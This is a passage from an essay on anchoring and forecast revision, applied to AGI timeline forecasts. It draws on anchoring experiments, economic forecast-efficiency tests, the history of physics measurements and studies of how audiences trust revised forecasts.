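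Later work confirms that anchoring exists but casts doubt on whether random numbers, like those from the wheel, cause it. Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured a different kind of quantity, or appeared only in passing. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* also rejects the claim that unrelated numbers seen in passing shift estimates. When the economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis set the anchor by rolling dice in front of students, the anchor had no effect on the prices at which the students would sell various products.

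A random number from a wheel can still sometimes anchor people's estimates. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, a randomized trial, participants who spun an 8 rated an imaginary patient's pain much higher than those who spun a 2. A wheel that stopped on a letter made no difference.

The best-replicated experiments use numbers that people could reasonably take as hints. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), 36 research teams repeated a set of well-known experiments with 6,344 people, and anchoring was among the effects that held up. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, participants learned that it was above or below a certain figure. Someone told that a mountain is higher than a given figure may assume that nobody would mention an absurdly low one.

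A forecaster's last published date is a much better hint than a random number, because it concerns the same event and she worked it out from real evidence. Any influence from a random number is a mistake, but her old forecast deserves some weight, and she is anchoring only if she gives it more than it deserves. Experiments with arbitrary numbers can't show how much weight an old forecast deserves.

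It is also uncertain whether people anchor in the way Tversky and Kahneman described. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people start at the anchor and adjust from it in one direction. It is therefore safer to define anchoring by its result, an estimate that stays closer to an earlier number than the evidence warrants.

### Reviewers who learn that they were wrong

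Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested whether people anchor on their own earlier judgements. They asked 108 researchers to review an invented computer science paper. One group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a rating by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other group saw the graph frozen on a frame where the improvement was 0.02. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working animation and let them revise.

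The reviewers' revised scores matched those of the group that saw the working graph from the start, as we would expect if the reviewers didn't anchor. Before the revision, a randomly chosen reviewer who had seen the working graph had a 64% chance of scoring the paper's evaluation higher than one who had seen the frozen graph (counting ties as half). After the revision, the chance was 49%.

Liu and colleagues had expected to find anchoring, which makes the result more credible, but their test could have missed a small effect. If the reviewers had kept a third of the original gap, the chance would have been about 55%, which a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish from 50%. The reviewers also had an easy excuse for their first score, whereas someone who has defended a date in public for years may find it harder to abandon, partly to protect their reputation.

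At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, reviewers changed the score in fewer than 10% of reviews after the authors replied. This could be anchoring, or most of the replies may have been unconvincing. Liu and colleagues could separate the two explanations only because they had a comparison group of reviewers with the same information but no earlier score.

### How much an old forecast should count

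Suppose a forecaster's old estimate for the arrival of AGI is 2040, with a standard deviation of 10 years. New evidence, independent of everything behind the old estimate, points to 2030 with a standard deviation of 5 years. If both are normal distributions (a simplification, since real timelines have a long right tail), she should weight each date by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

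weight on the old estimate = (1/10²) / (1/10² + 1/5²) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

new forecast = 0.2 × 2040 + 0.8 × 2030 = 2032

The new standard deviation is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5 years. If she moves only three years, she is anchoring, and if she moves all ten, she is overreacting. The last column shows how far off she would typically be (the root-mean-square error) if she used the same weight in many such cases.

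| New forecast | Weight on the old estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 0.7 | 7.2 years |
| 2032 | 0.2 | 4.5 years |
| 2030 | 0 | 5.0 years |

Here, ignoring the old estimate adds little to her typical error, because the new evidence is four times as precise. But if the new evidence had a standard deviation of 20 years, the right forecast would be 2038, and ignoring the old estimate would raise her typical error from 8.9 years to 20.

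A critic who sees only the dates can't tell whether she gave the old date too much weight, because moving to 2037 would have been exactly right if the old date's standard deviation had been 3.3 years instead of 10.

According to AI Futures Project, the two versions of the group's model in April 2025 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the Superhuman Coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030. He allowed for the model being flawed or incomplete, and gave some weight to other methods, which mostly produced later dates. An outsider might have called this anchoring, since his previous forecasts had also been later than the model's. But in July he moved his AGI median later by two years, partly because of corrections to the model, so he had been right not to trust it fully.

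The calculation assumes that the new evidence is independent of the old. Often it isn't, because a forecaster making a new estimate considers everything she knows. Suppose she arrives at 2032 this way. That date already reflects the evidence that led her to 2040. If she then averages it with her old forecast, using the same weights, she gets 2033.6 and has counted the old evidence twice.

Even if the two estimates in the example overlapped only partly, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the right weight on the old one would be zero. Whether she should look back at her old date therefore depends on whether she is weighing a new piece of evidence or judging all the evidence again.

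### One event, four revisions

A simple model shows what anchoring does to a series of forecasts. Let E(t) be the date that all the evidence supports at time t, with the older evidence already given its proper weight. Let F(t) be the date the forecaster publishes. If she always stays partway towards her previous number, then

F(t) = λF(t−1) + (1−λ)E(t)

where λ is the share of her old forecast that she keeps. If λ is 0, she publishes what the evidence supports. If it is 0.7, she closes only 30% of the gap each time. Suppose that one piece of news moves E from 2040 to 2030 and nothing else happens:

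| Forecast | Evidence supports | She publishes | Revision in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2040 | 2040 | |
| First after it | 2030 | 2037 | −3.0 |
| Second | 2030 | 2034.9 | −2.1 |
| Third | 2030 | 2033.4 | −1.5 |
| Fourth | 2030 | 2032.4 | −1.0 |

All four of her revisions respond to a single event, but because they go in the same direction, her readers may think that evidence for early AGI keeps coming in.

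To see why her revisions resemble one another, write R(t) for the revision F(t) − F(t−1). Subtracting the equation for one forecast from the equation for the next gives

R(t) = λR(t−1) + (1−λ)[E(t) − E(t−1)]

The last bracket is the effect of new information. If E is a properly formed mean date, nobody can predict that effect from earlier revisions, so successive revisions have a correlation of λ over a long record. This correlation is zero for a forecaster who doesn't anchor, as the martingale property requires.

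A reader who knows her λ can correct for the anchoring after her first revision. He multiplies the revision by λ/(1−λ), which is 7/3 here, and adds the result to her new date. She moved her date three years earlier, to 2037, so he moves it another seven years earlier and gets 2030, the date her forecasts are approaching.

Anchoring also hides changes of direction. Suppose that after she publishes 2037, reassuring news moves E from 2030 to 2034. Her next forecast is 0.7 × 2037 + 0.3 × 2034, or 2036.1, so she announces an earlier date even though E has just moved four years later. If the effects of news are normally distributed, someone with a λ of 0.7 will reverse direction after only about a quarter of her revisions, whereas someone who doesn't anchor will do so after half of them.

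A negative λ represents overreaction. With λ = −0.2, the same news moves her forecast from 2040 to 2028, then back to 2030.4. A reversal can therefore come from overreaction as well as from new evidence.

The AGI medians of the two AI Futures forecasters have moved quite differently. Lifland's fell by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years between 2021 and April 2025, and the later cuts could be the last steps of a slow adjustment. But he gives new evidence for some of them. In December 2024, for instance, he cited AI systems scoring higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. If Kokotajlo's λ were 0.7, his two-year cut in December 2022 should have led to further cuts of 1.4 years and then about a year, unless other news cancelled them out. His median instead stayed at 2027, which shows no sign of slow adjustment. Neither man has revised often enough for anyone to estimate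 λ well, and a proper test would need much larger sets of forecasts.

A published number can also lag behind a forecaster's beliefs because it is hard to change, as the date in *AI 2027* lagged behind Kokotajlo's. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team could easily adjust the scenario's figures for computing power, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making AI progress within it twice as fast or slow, would have taken a great deal of work.

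### Making foreseeable revisions now

A forecaster who publishes 2037 when her evidence supports 2030 can foresee her next few revisions. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people should make such revisions immediately, though the delay that concerns him has a different cause. People may accept that AI will improve, but this may not feel real to them until they see the improved systems, so they change their estimates when the improvements they expected arrive.

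His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Someone gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If she saw such a model, she would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it disappointed her, at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But she can't yet imagine how alarmed she would be. She guesses that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her probability of a catastrophe only to 20%, which makes her probability today 18%. Carlsmith shows how this could cost her money. Suppose she agrees now that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 by then, but when the time comes, she thinks it is worth $50 and has to sell it for $30.

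Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake about whether we live in a computer simulation. A friend remarked that many intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Months later, researchers published a paper about 25 artificial agents in a simulated town, and he felt himself take the idea that we live in one more seriously. Yet he would already have given a very high probability to seeing something like that paper.

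People shouldn't always defer to their future reactions. Someone afraid of flying knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith says deciding when to defer is a matter of judgement. On AI, he usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, and he thinks he should do so even if that later self turns out to be less afraid.

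A timeline forecaster can apply the method to a result she expects to see, such as the next model's score on a test she follows. She writes down the chance of a high score and of a low one, and the probability she would give to AGI by 2030 after each. If the weighted average of those two AGI probabilities differs from her current one, at least one of the numbers is wrong. She should do this with probabilities rather than a median, since a median can drift for good reasons.

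### Should forecasters ignore their past projections?

A stricter rule would be to disregard old forecasts and ask each time what today's evidence supports. A forecaster who managed this would have a λ of zero and would revise only once for each piece of news.

Carlsmith offers some support for the rule in a passage on "just saying 'oops'". He imagines a sceptic who once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002% and is now inclined to say 20%. The old number implied a chance of at most one in a million that she would ever go that high, so she may feel obliged to settle on something lower. Carlsmith thinks this would be a mistake, because the old number may have been far too low and she probably never worked out what it implied about her future estimates. He more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it. He isn't sure he had seen enough new evidence in between to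 justify that, and he suspects he was just wrong the first time.

But he also advises people to learn what they can from their earlier selves, who may have known something they have since forgotten. Lifland, for example, only half remembers why he revised his timelines twice in 2024. He thinks he made the first revision probably because progress was faster than expected, and the second at least partly because he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines. A fresh estimate would leave out any good evidence he saw then and has since forgotten. But if he had mainly absorbed his colleagues' mood, leaving that out might improve the forecast. Without notes from the time, nobody can tell how much weight the old number deserves.

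Fresh estimates are also noisy. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, while on others the argument for catastrophe strikes him as oddly specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that the part changes over time. Suppose a forecaster's fresh estimates vary independently around the date her evidence supports, with a standard deviation of three years. If she publishes each one, the changes between consecutive forecasts will have a standard deviation of more than four years even when her evidence hasn't changed. Successive revisions will also tend to reverse one another, with a correlation of −0.5.

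She can reduce the noise by averaging each new estimate with her last forecast, which is the same arithmetic as anchoring. The best weight depends on how much really changes between forecasts. If news typically moves the date by one year and her estimates have three years of noise, the Kalman filter, the standard formula for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings, gives a best weight of 0.72 on the old forecast. That is almost the same λ that made her forecasts so much worse in the earlier example, where she knew exactly what the evidence supported.

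A high λ is therefore not always a fault, and the correlation between her revisions is a better sign of anchoring. If she averages with the best weight, her revisions are uncorrelated. Too much weight on the old forecast makes the correlation positive, and too little makes it negative.

The rule works best for a forecaster who keeps good notes and can make careful, repeatable estimates. Someone who relies on memory and quick judgement would lose more by following it.

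### Estimating afresh

Knowing about anchoring doesn't seem to prevent it. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated earlier experiments and found that warning people didn't change the size of the effect. Neither did a distracting mental task or how much a person enjoys hard thinking. The evidence on incentives is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying for accuracy didn't help, whereas Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that used incentives or some method of reducing bias.

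Choosing forecasters who resist anchoring isn't practical either. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing tests can't reliably measure how prone a person is to anchoring.

A forecaster can instead change the order in which she works:

- She lists the current evidence and writes down a full distribution before opening her last forecast. Doing this on four separate days and averaging would halve the noise if the errors were independent, and it gives more of her evidence a chance to come to mind.
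- She then compares the result with the old forecast and its notes. If the gap is larger than recent news can explain, she looks for something she has forgotten or an earlier mistake. Forgotten evidence goes into the new estimate, and the old date gets no further weight.
- She records her reasons along with the new number, so that next time she can check the evidence itself.

She probably remembers her old date, which weakens this method. Kokotajlo, for example, almost certainly remembers 2027. A colleague who hasn't seen the previous forecast could make a separate estimate from the same notes, but anyone who works on AI timelines probably knows the group's dates.

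Asking the question in a different form can also expose an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for a low and a high figure, each chosen so that the true value had only a 10% chance of lying beyond it, which implies odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw the first group's typical answers and judged the odds directly, and their median was only 3 to 1. The first group had started from its best guess, and the second perhaps from even odds. A timeline forecaster could likewise choose a median year and work outwards to the 10% and 90% dates, then separately give the probability of arrival by 2028, 2030 and 2040. If the two sets of answers disagree, at least one set depends on where she started.

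Forecasters give an old date less direct influence when they build the new one from separate inputs, as AI Futures Project did in April 2026. But they can anchor on their previous inputs too. The group shortened its estimate of METR's doubling time partly because of new measurements and partly because it had further analyzed data it already had, so its previous figure may not have fully reflected that data. It helps to choose the inputs before seeing the date they produce, as the group mostly did in August.

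The design that Liu and colleagues used with reviewers could test these methods on timelines. One group of forecasters would see half of the evidence, publish a date, and then see the rest and revise. A second group would see all the evidence before giving a date. If the first group's final dates were closer to its initial dates than the second group's dates were, the difference would measure the anchoring. Researchers could then check whether hiding the first date reduced it, without waiting for AGI to arrive.

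## Evidence that forecasters revise too little or too much

A few forecasts of a single event can't show whether someone anchors. Economists have far more data, because professional forecasters have published predictions of inflation, growth and oil prices several times a year for decades. Physicists have measured the same constants repeatedly for even longer. In economics, averages of many forecasts usually respond too slowly to news, while individual forecasters more often respond too strongly, and both can happen in the same group at the same time.

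### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus calls a forecast *efficient* if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of everything she could have known. But she knew her own past forecasts, so *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tests the weaker condition that her past revisions should not predict her next revision or her eventual error.

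The test uses a series of forecasts of one outcome, such as the price of oil in December 1990. The tester subtracts each forecast from the next to get the revisions, then checks whether each revision correlates with the one before it. The correlation is zero if the forecasts are efficient, positive if the forecaster anchors, and negative if the forecaster overreacts.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation. If the tests were independent and efficient forecasters were equally likely to get either sign, the chance of at least 50 positive results would be about one in 43 trillion. That figure overstates the evidence, because one jump in the oil price can move forecasts of inflation, energy use and growth together. Even if the 51 tests were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance of all ten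 being positive would be about one in a thousand.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their consensus forecast between 1978 and 1982. The forecasts incorporated news slowly, which is consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes, and there were some signs that they moved towards the consensus. The revisions all come from a five-year period, so they reflect a much smaller number of economic shocks. The test also can't distinguish a forecaster whose beliefs change slowly from one who changes her mind at once but adjusts her published forecast gradually.

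The test is useful for studying AI timelines because it doesn't need an outcome. *Are published oil price forecasts efficient?* recommends it partly because forecasters can use it to learn from their past revisions before the event happens. But it needs a long record. Kokotajlo's nine revisions of his AGI median give eight pairs of neighbouring revisions, and with so few pairs the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take more than forty pairs.

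*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools the revisions for several events to get a stronger test when there are only a few forecasts of each event. This would help less with AI, because a forecaster's dates for different milestones tend to move together.

### A slow consensus of people who overreact

Once the outcomes are known, economists can use a more direct test. They subtract each forecast from the outcome to get the error, then check whether the forecaster's latest revision predicts that error. If inflation still tends to exceed forecasts just after forecasters raise them, they didn't raise them enough.

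In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found this pattern in consensus forecasts (averages over many forecasters) of inflation and other economic variables. They didn't conclude that the forecasters were irrational, because each one might respond correctly to what they have noticed. But nobody notices everything, so the average lags behind the group's combined information.

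*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to individuals as well. It used two American surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time, to study 22 series on subjects such as growth, unemployment, housing starts and interest rates, some running from 1968 to 2016. The consensus was usually too slow, as in the earlier study. But most individual forecasters overreacted, so when one raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

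An example shows how both can happen. Suppose inflation will turn out two points higher than everyone expects. Each forecaster gets her own noisy hint of this, perhaps from her clients. The hints are so unreliable that each forecaster does best to move her forecast only a quarter as far as her hint suggests. Some hints are too high and others too low, but they average about two points across the group.

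| | Forecasters give hints the correct weight | Forecasters react 50% too strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by one forecaster whose hint suggests +4 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Average outcome after a hint of +4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Revision in the consensus | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Actual outcome this time | +2.0 | +2.0 |

In the right-hand column, the individual moves half a point further than her hint justifies, while the consensus still falls 1.25 points short. The consensus falls short because averaging removes the noise from the hints but not the discount each forecaster had already applied to her own hint for that noise.

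The 50% in the table is the average overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimated. It suggests that readers should treat a group's revision differently from one person's. In the example, they should multiply a consensus revision by 8/3 but reverse a third of an individual's revision. The numbers would be different for real AI forecasts, and nobody has estimated them.

Yudkowsky criticized Metaculus for updating predictably. But its published dates combine many people's forecasts, and a foreseeable drift in the combined date doesn't show that individual forecasters update too slowly. This defense is weaker for Metaculus than for economists, because Metaculus users can see the group's forecast and read one another's comments, so they have less private information.

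The economists' results also vary by subject. Individual forecasters of short-term interest rates underreacted, and other researchers found the same among analysts who forecast companies' earnings a year ahead. For long-term earnings growth, even consensus forecasts overreact. Overreaction was weaker for series in which changes last longer. That might be mildly reassuring about AI forecasts, since AI capabilities seldom disappear once developers have learned how to produce them, but forecasting bond yields is very different from forecasting AGI.

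Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, disagrees about individual forecasters. He finds that survey respondents respond too little to new information and stay too close to past forecasts, for every variable and forecast horizon he examined. He also finds, as Bordalo and colleagues note, that forecasters whose forecasts were above the group's average tend to revise them downwards next time.

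The two sides may partly be describing the same behaviour. A forecaster who overreacts to a hint ends up far from the average, and when she later corrects her mistake, she moves back towards it, as someone copying the average would. Evidence from outside economics is closer to Bordalo's result, since the volunteer forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data moved their forecasts about 20% too much.

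### Ranges that are too narrow

Interest rates fell for most of the period that Bordalo and colleagues studied, and the consensus forecasts were systematically too high. Forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend. The decline was a single long episode that is much easier to recognize in hindsight, even though the errors look like the same mistake repeated for decades.

Official energy projections suggest that forecasters' ranges can also be too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report on nearly 400 US government projections of 1990 energy demand, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each has a low, a middle and a high figure. The government didn't state how likely the outcome was to fall between the low and high figures, so the analysts assumed 68%, the share of a normal distribution within one standard deviation of the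 mean. On that assumption, the curve that best fitted the errors puts almost half of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the middle figure, compared with about 5% for a normal distribution with the right spread.

The 1987 projections for 1990 were generally more accurate than the 1983 ones. But their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the stated uncertainty, and the government had not become any better at judging how much it knew.

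A forecaster who is too sure of her old forecast will revise too little even if she does the arithmetic correctly. Suppose she forecasts AGI for 2040 and thinks her standard deviation is 5 years, when it should be 15. New evidence points to 2030, with a standard deviation that really is 5 years. She therefore gives the two dates equal weight and publishes 2035. With the correct standard deviation, she would have given the old date a weight of only 10% and published 2031. An outsider would think she was clinging to her old date, but her error was overestimating its precision. If she had overestimated the precision of the new evidence to the same degree, the two errors would have cancelled out and she would have published 2031.

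### The charge of the electron

In *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), the physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story about scientists who stayed too close to an earlier number. Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops fall, but his value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last until physicists settled on the right value. He thought that experimenters who got a number far above Millikan's searched for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to Millikan's "didn't look so hard".

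*Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) lists several of the measurements, in zeptocoulombs (a very small unit of charge):

| Measurement | Charge | Share of Millikan's error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, 1913 | 159.2 | 0% |
| Wadlund, 1928 | 159.24 | 4% |
| Bäcklin, 1929 | 159.88 | 67% |
| Bearden, 1931 | 160.31 | 109% |
| Modern value | 160.218 | 100% |

The numbers are compatible with Feynman's story but are weak evidence for it. The values rise in order, as he described, but the rise took three years, and the last measurement overshot. Three results are too few to show a gradual climb, and Feynman inferred what the experimenters were thinking without naming any of them.

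The mechanism he proposed would work, however. Suppose the true value is one unit above the accepted one and measurements scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. Experimenters publish every result below the true value, but recheck those above it and find a reason to discard half. The published results will average only about 0.73 units above the accepted value, so the next team starts from a number that is still too low. Every experimenter may have had a genuine reason for discarding a result, but the average is biased because they looked for reasons only among the high results.

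Other cases are better documented. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, they expected a value of 1 and got 1.02, although the correct value is roughly 2. Around the same time, an American named Barnett independently got 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about their result, he repeated his experiments and reported between 1.1 and 1.4. Because Barnett had measured the g-factor before he knew their result, his case is much better evidence of imitation than a series of similar results would be.

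Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, studied the history of many constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This should happen about 2% of the time, but according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter it happened about 10% to 40% of the time. Measurements of the speed of light stayed close to one value for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but Henrion and Fischhoff report that later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

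Physicists may report error bars that are too small because they overlooked a flaw in their equipment, so such error bars don't prove that they copied one another. But one comparison in the study suggests that expectations influenced the results. Experimenters who compared two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, knew that the ratio should be exactly 1. Jeng reports that, given their own error bars, the odds were 200 to 1 against their results being so close to 1 by chance.

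Physicists address this with *blind analysis*. A group led by William Fairbank was searching for free quarks, which should carry a third of an electron's charge. It measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what the theory predicted. The group then added a hidden random number to its data and subtracted it only after finishing all the calculations. The charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory. A timeline forecaster could do something similar by having a colleague add a secret number of years to her model's output. She would then have to decide whether the model needed more checking without knowing whether it agreed with her last forecast.

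### Cotra's forecast and its successors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Bio Anchors" was the most important AI timeline of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated how fast their *effective compute* was growing, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Her forecast for AGI was centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

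*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, blames most of the error in Cotra's forecast on her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data put the figure at about 200%, which means efficiency triples every year. Spending and chip prices were close to her forecasts.

The post describes the distance to AGI as about twelve powers of ten in effective compute. If growth is steady, each assumption about algorithms implies a different wait from 2020:

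| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| 1.7 times (the main paper she used) | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| 3 times (later data) | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| 3 times, with later data on computation too | 10.7 times | 12 years |

The second row shows why this wasn't ordinary anchoring. Cotra took her starting figure from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then adjusted it towards slower progress, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities an AGI would need. Her forecast would have been nearer to the later data if she had stayed closer to her starting figure. Most of the error, though, came from the study itself, which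 measured progress on an easy task, while progress at the frontier has been much faster.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized it for using single values for important inputs when it should have used ranges. The stated uncertainty was too small, as it was in the official energy projections.

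In 2023, Tom Davidson published an updated version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Like the earlier forecast, his assumed slow algorithmic progress, so a reader who treated the two as independent evidence for a date in the 2040s or later would have counted the same mistake twice. When John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

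According to the post, 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. That is a reason to check the calculation more carefully, because a surprising answer would have been scrutinized anyway. Cotra's large revision from the 2050s to 2040 shows that she was willing to abandon a well-known number, but a single revision can't show whether her successive revisions are correlated.

### Which way other forecasters moved

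In April 2026, a forecaster who had noticed Kokotajlo and Lifland changing direction charted other people's AGI forecasts to see whether they had also changed direction. The chart covers people who had given at least two specific dates with some measure of uncertainty, and sorts their forecasts into four periods: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026.

| Period | Most common direction | Details |
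|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Earlier | Some exceptions, including Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Later | Included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and the Metaculus community; only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who revised, including the chart's maker |

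The chart follows individuals because an average can change without anyone changing their mind. If five people forecast 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2050, the median is 2032. If the two with the latest dates stop taking part, the median falls to 2030. The Metaculus community's shift in 2025 could be partly due to such changes in who took part, since people join and leave its questions all the time.

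The chart has several weaknesses, most of which its maker points out. The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definition from one forecast to the next. The chart is meant to show forecasts of AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. But it treats a "superhuman coder" as close enough to a system that can do 99% of remote work, though most forecasters would expect the coder to arrive first. Its maker also had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges to show them all as 80% intervals.

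Forecasters can seem to reverse their views when they have only changed the definition of what they are forecasting. If a forecaster gives a date for a coding milestone, then one for all remote work, and then one for coding again, her dates will move later and then earlier even if her beliefs stay the same. This could explain some individual lines on the chart, but it doesn't explain well why nearly everyone moved the same way, unless they all changed their definitions together.

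The group "everyone who revised" also excludes forecasters who looked at the evidence in early 2026 and kept the same date. They matter because deciding not to revise is a response to the evidence too.

### Anchoring, shared news or imitation

The chart provides little support for strong anchoring. Someone who keeps 70% of her old forecast each time would move it earlier, then later, then earlier again, or the reverse, in only about 8% of three-revision records, compared with 25% for someone who doesn't anchor. This pattern therefore favours the forecaster who doesn't anchor by about three to one. That ratio applies to one person with all three revisions, and it can't be multiplied by the number of people on the chart because they were all reacting to the same few years of AI progress.

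Shared news is the simplest explanation for the agreement in early 2026. Everyone could see METR's new measurements and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and both suggested faster progress. Such agreement would still be unusual in economics, where Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters revise in different directions in any one quarter. AI forecasters may rely on less evidence than economic forecasters do, or watch each other more closely.

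There is direct evidence that forecasters influence each other. Lifland attributes part of his mid-2024 revision to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. The chart's maker goes further and treats other people's past revisions as a reason to revise now. Revising in response to others can be sensible, as long as a forecaster doesn't count the same METR measurement again for every colleague who reacted to it.

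Whether she is following a group or a person also matters. The economic studies suggest that a group's average forecast often moves too little at first, while an individual often revises too much. The April 2026 revisions would fit the pattern of a slow group, since Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in August and November. But they had new evidence both times, so the later revisions may not be due to slowness at all. The best sign of slowness is that Anthropic's own estimate had already been public for six weeks, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in November.

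The chart can't show who moved first, because it combines forecasts made months apart into a single period. To detect imitation, a researcher would need to know exactly when each forecast was made and use a fixed definition of AGI. She could then check whether forecasters tend to move towards the group's previous average after allowing for the news that arrived in between, as Fuhrer did with economists. Even this would leave some doubt, because the group's average contains real information. A clearer test would copy Barnett's accidental one from 1915, by having forecasters write down a date for AGI before seeing anyone else's and another afterwards.

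## How audiences judge a forecaster who revises

Readers rarely know enough to check whether a revision was justified. They usually see an old number and a new one, and use them to decide whether to keep trusting the forecaster. Psychologists have studied how people make this decision when the subject is snowfall, climate change, business pitches or politics. None of the experiments below used AI timelines, but they suggest which revisions will make readers trust a forecaster less.

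### Snow forecasts that change overnight

Weather forecasters are sometimes reluctant to change a forecast because they fear losing the public's trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether that fear is justified in an experiment with psychology students. The students advised schools on whether to close on a Wednesday, after seeing one snow forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. They lost two points if they advised closing, and six if they advised staying open and six or more inches of snow fell. They could exchange leftover points for money. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

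Half of the Tuesday forecasts repeated Monday's number and half changed it, usually by two inches. Half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right and half were two inches off. The table gives the loss of trust as Cohen's *d*, a standardized difference. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Changed forecast, rated before the outcome | Changed forecast, rated after the outcome | Wrong forecast |
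|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

In every experiment, being wrong reduced trust more than changing the forecast did. Experiment 3 is the fairest comparison, because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch threshold for closing schools. The difference in lost trust was also smallest in that experiment.

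Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Forecasts that changed and were right earned more trust than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong, although the difference in experiment 3 (3.21 against 3.11) could have been chance. But a forecaster has to choose before she knows which number is right. If either her old number or the new one is correct, and she cares only about trust, the average ratings imply that she should publish the new one only if she is at least about 65% sure of it in experiment 1, 75% in experiment 2 and 89% in experiment 3. These audiences therefore gave forecasters some reason to keep a number they thought was probably wrong, even though they punished errors more than changes.

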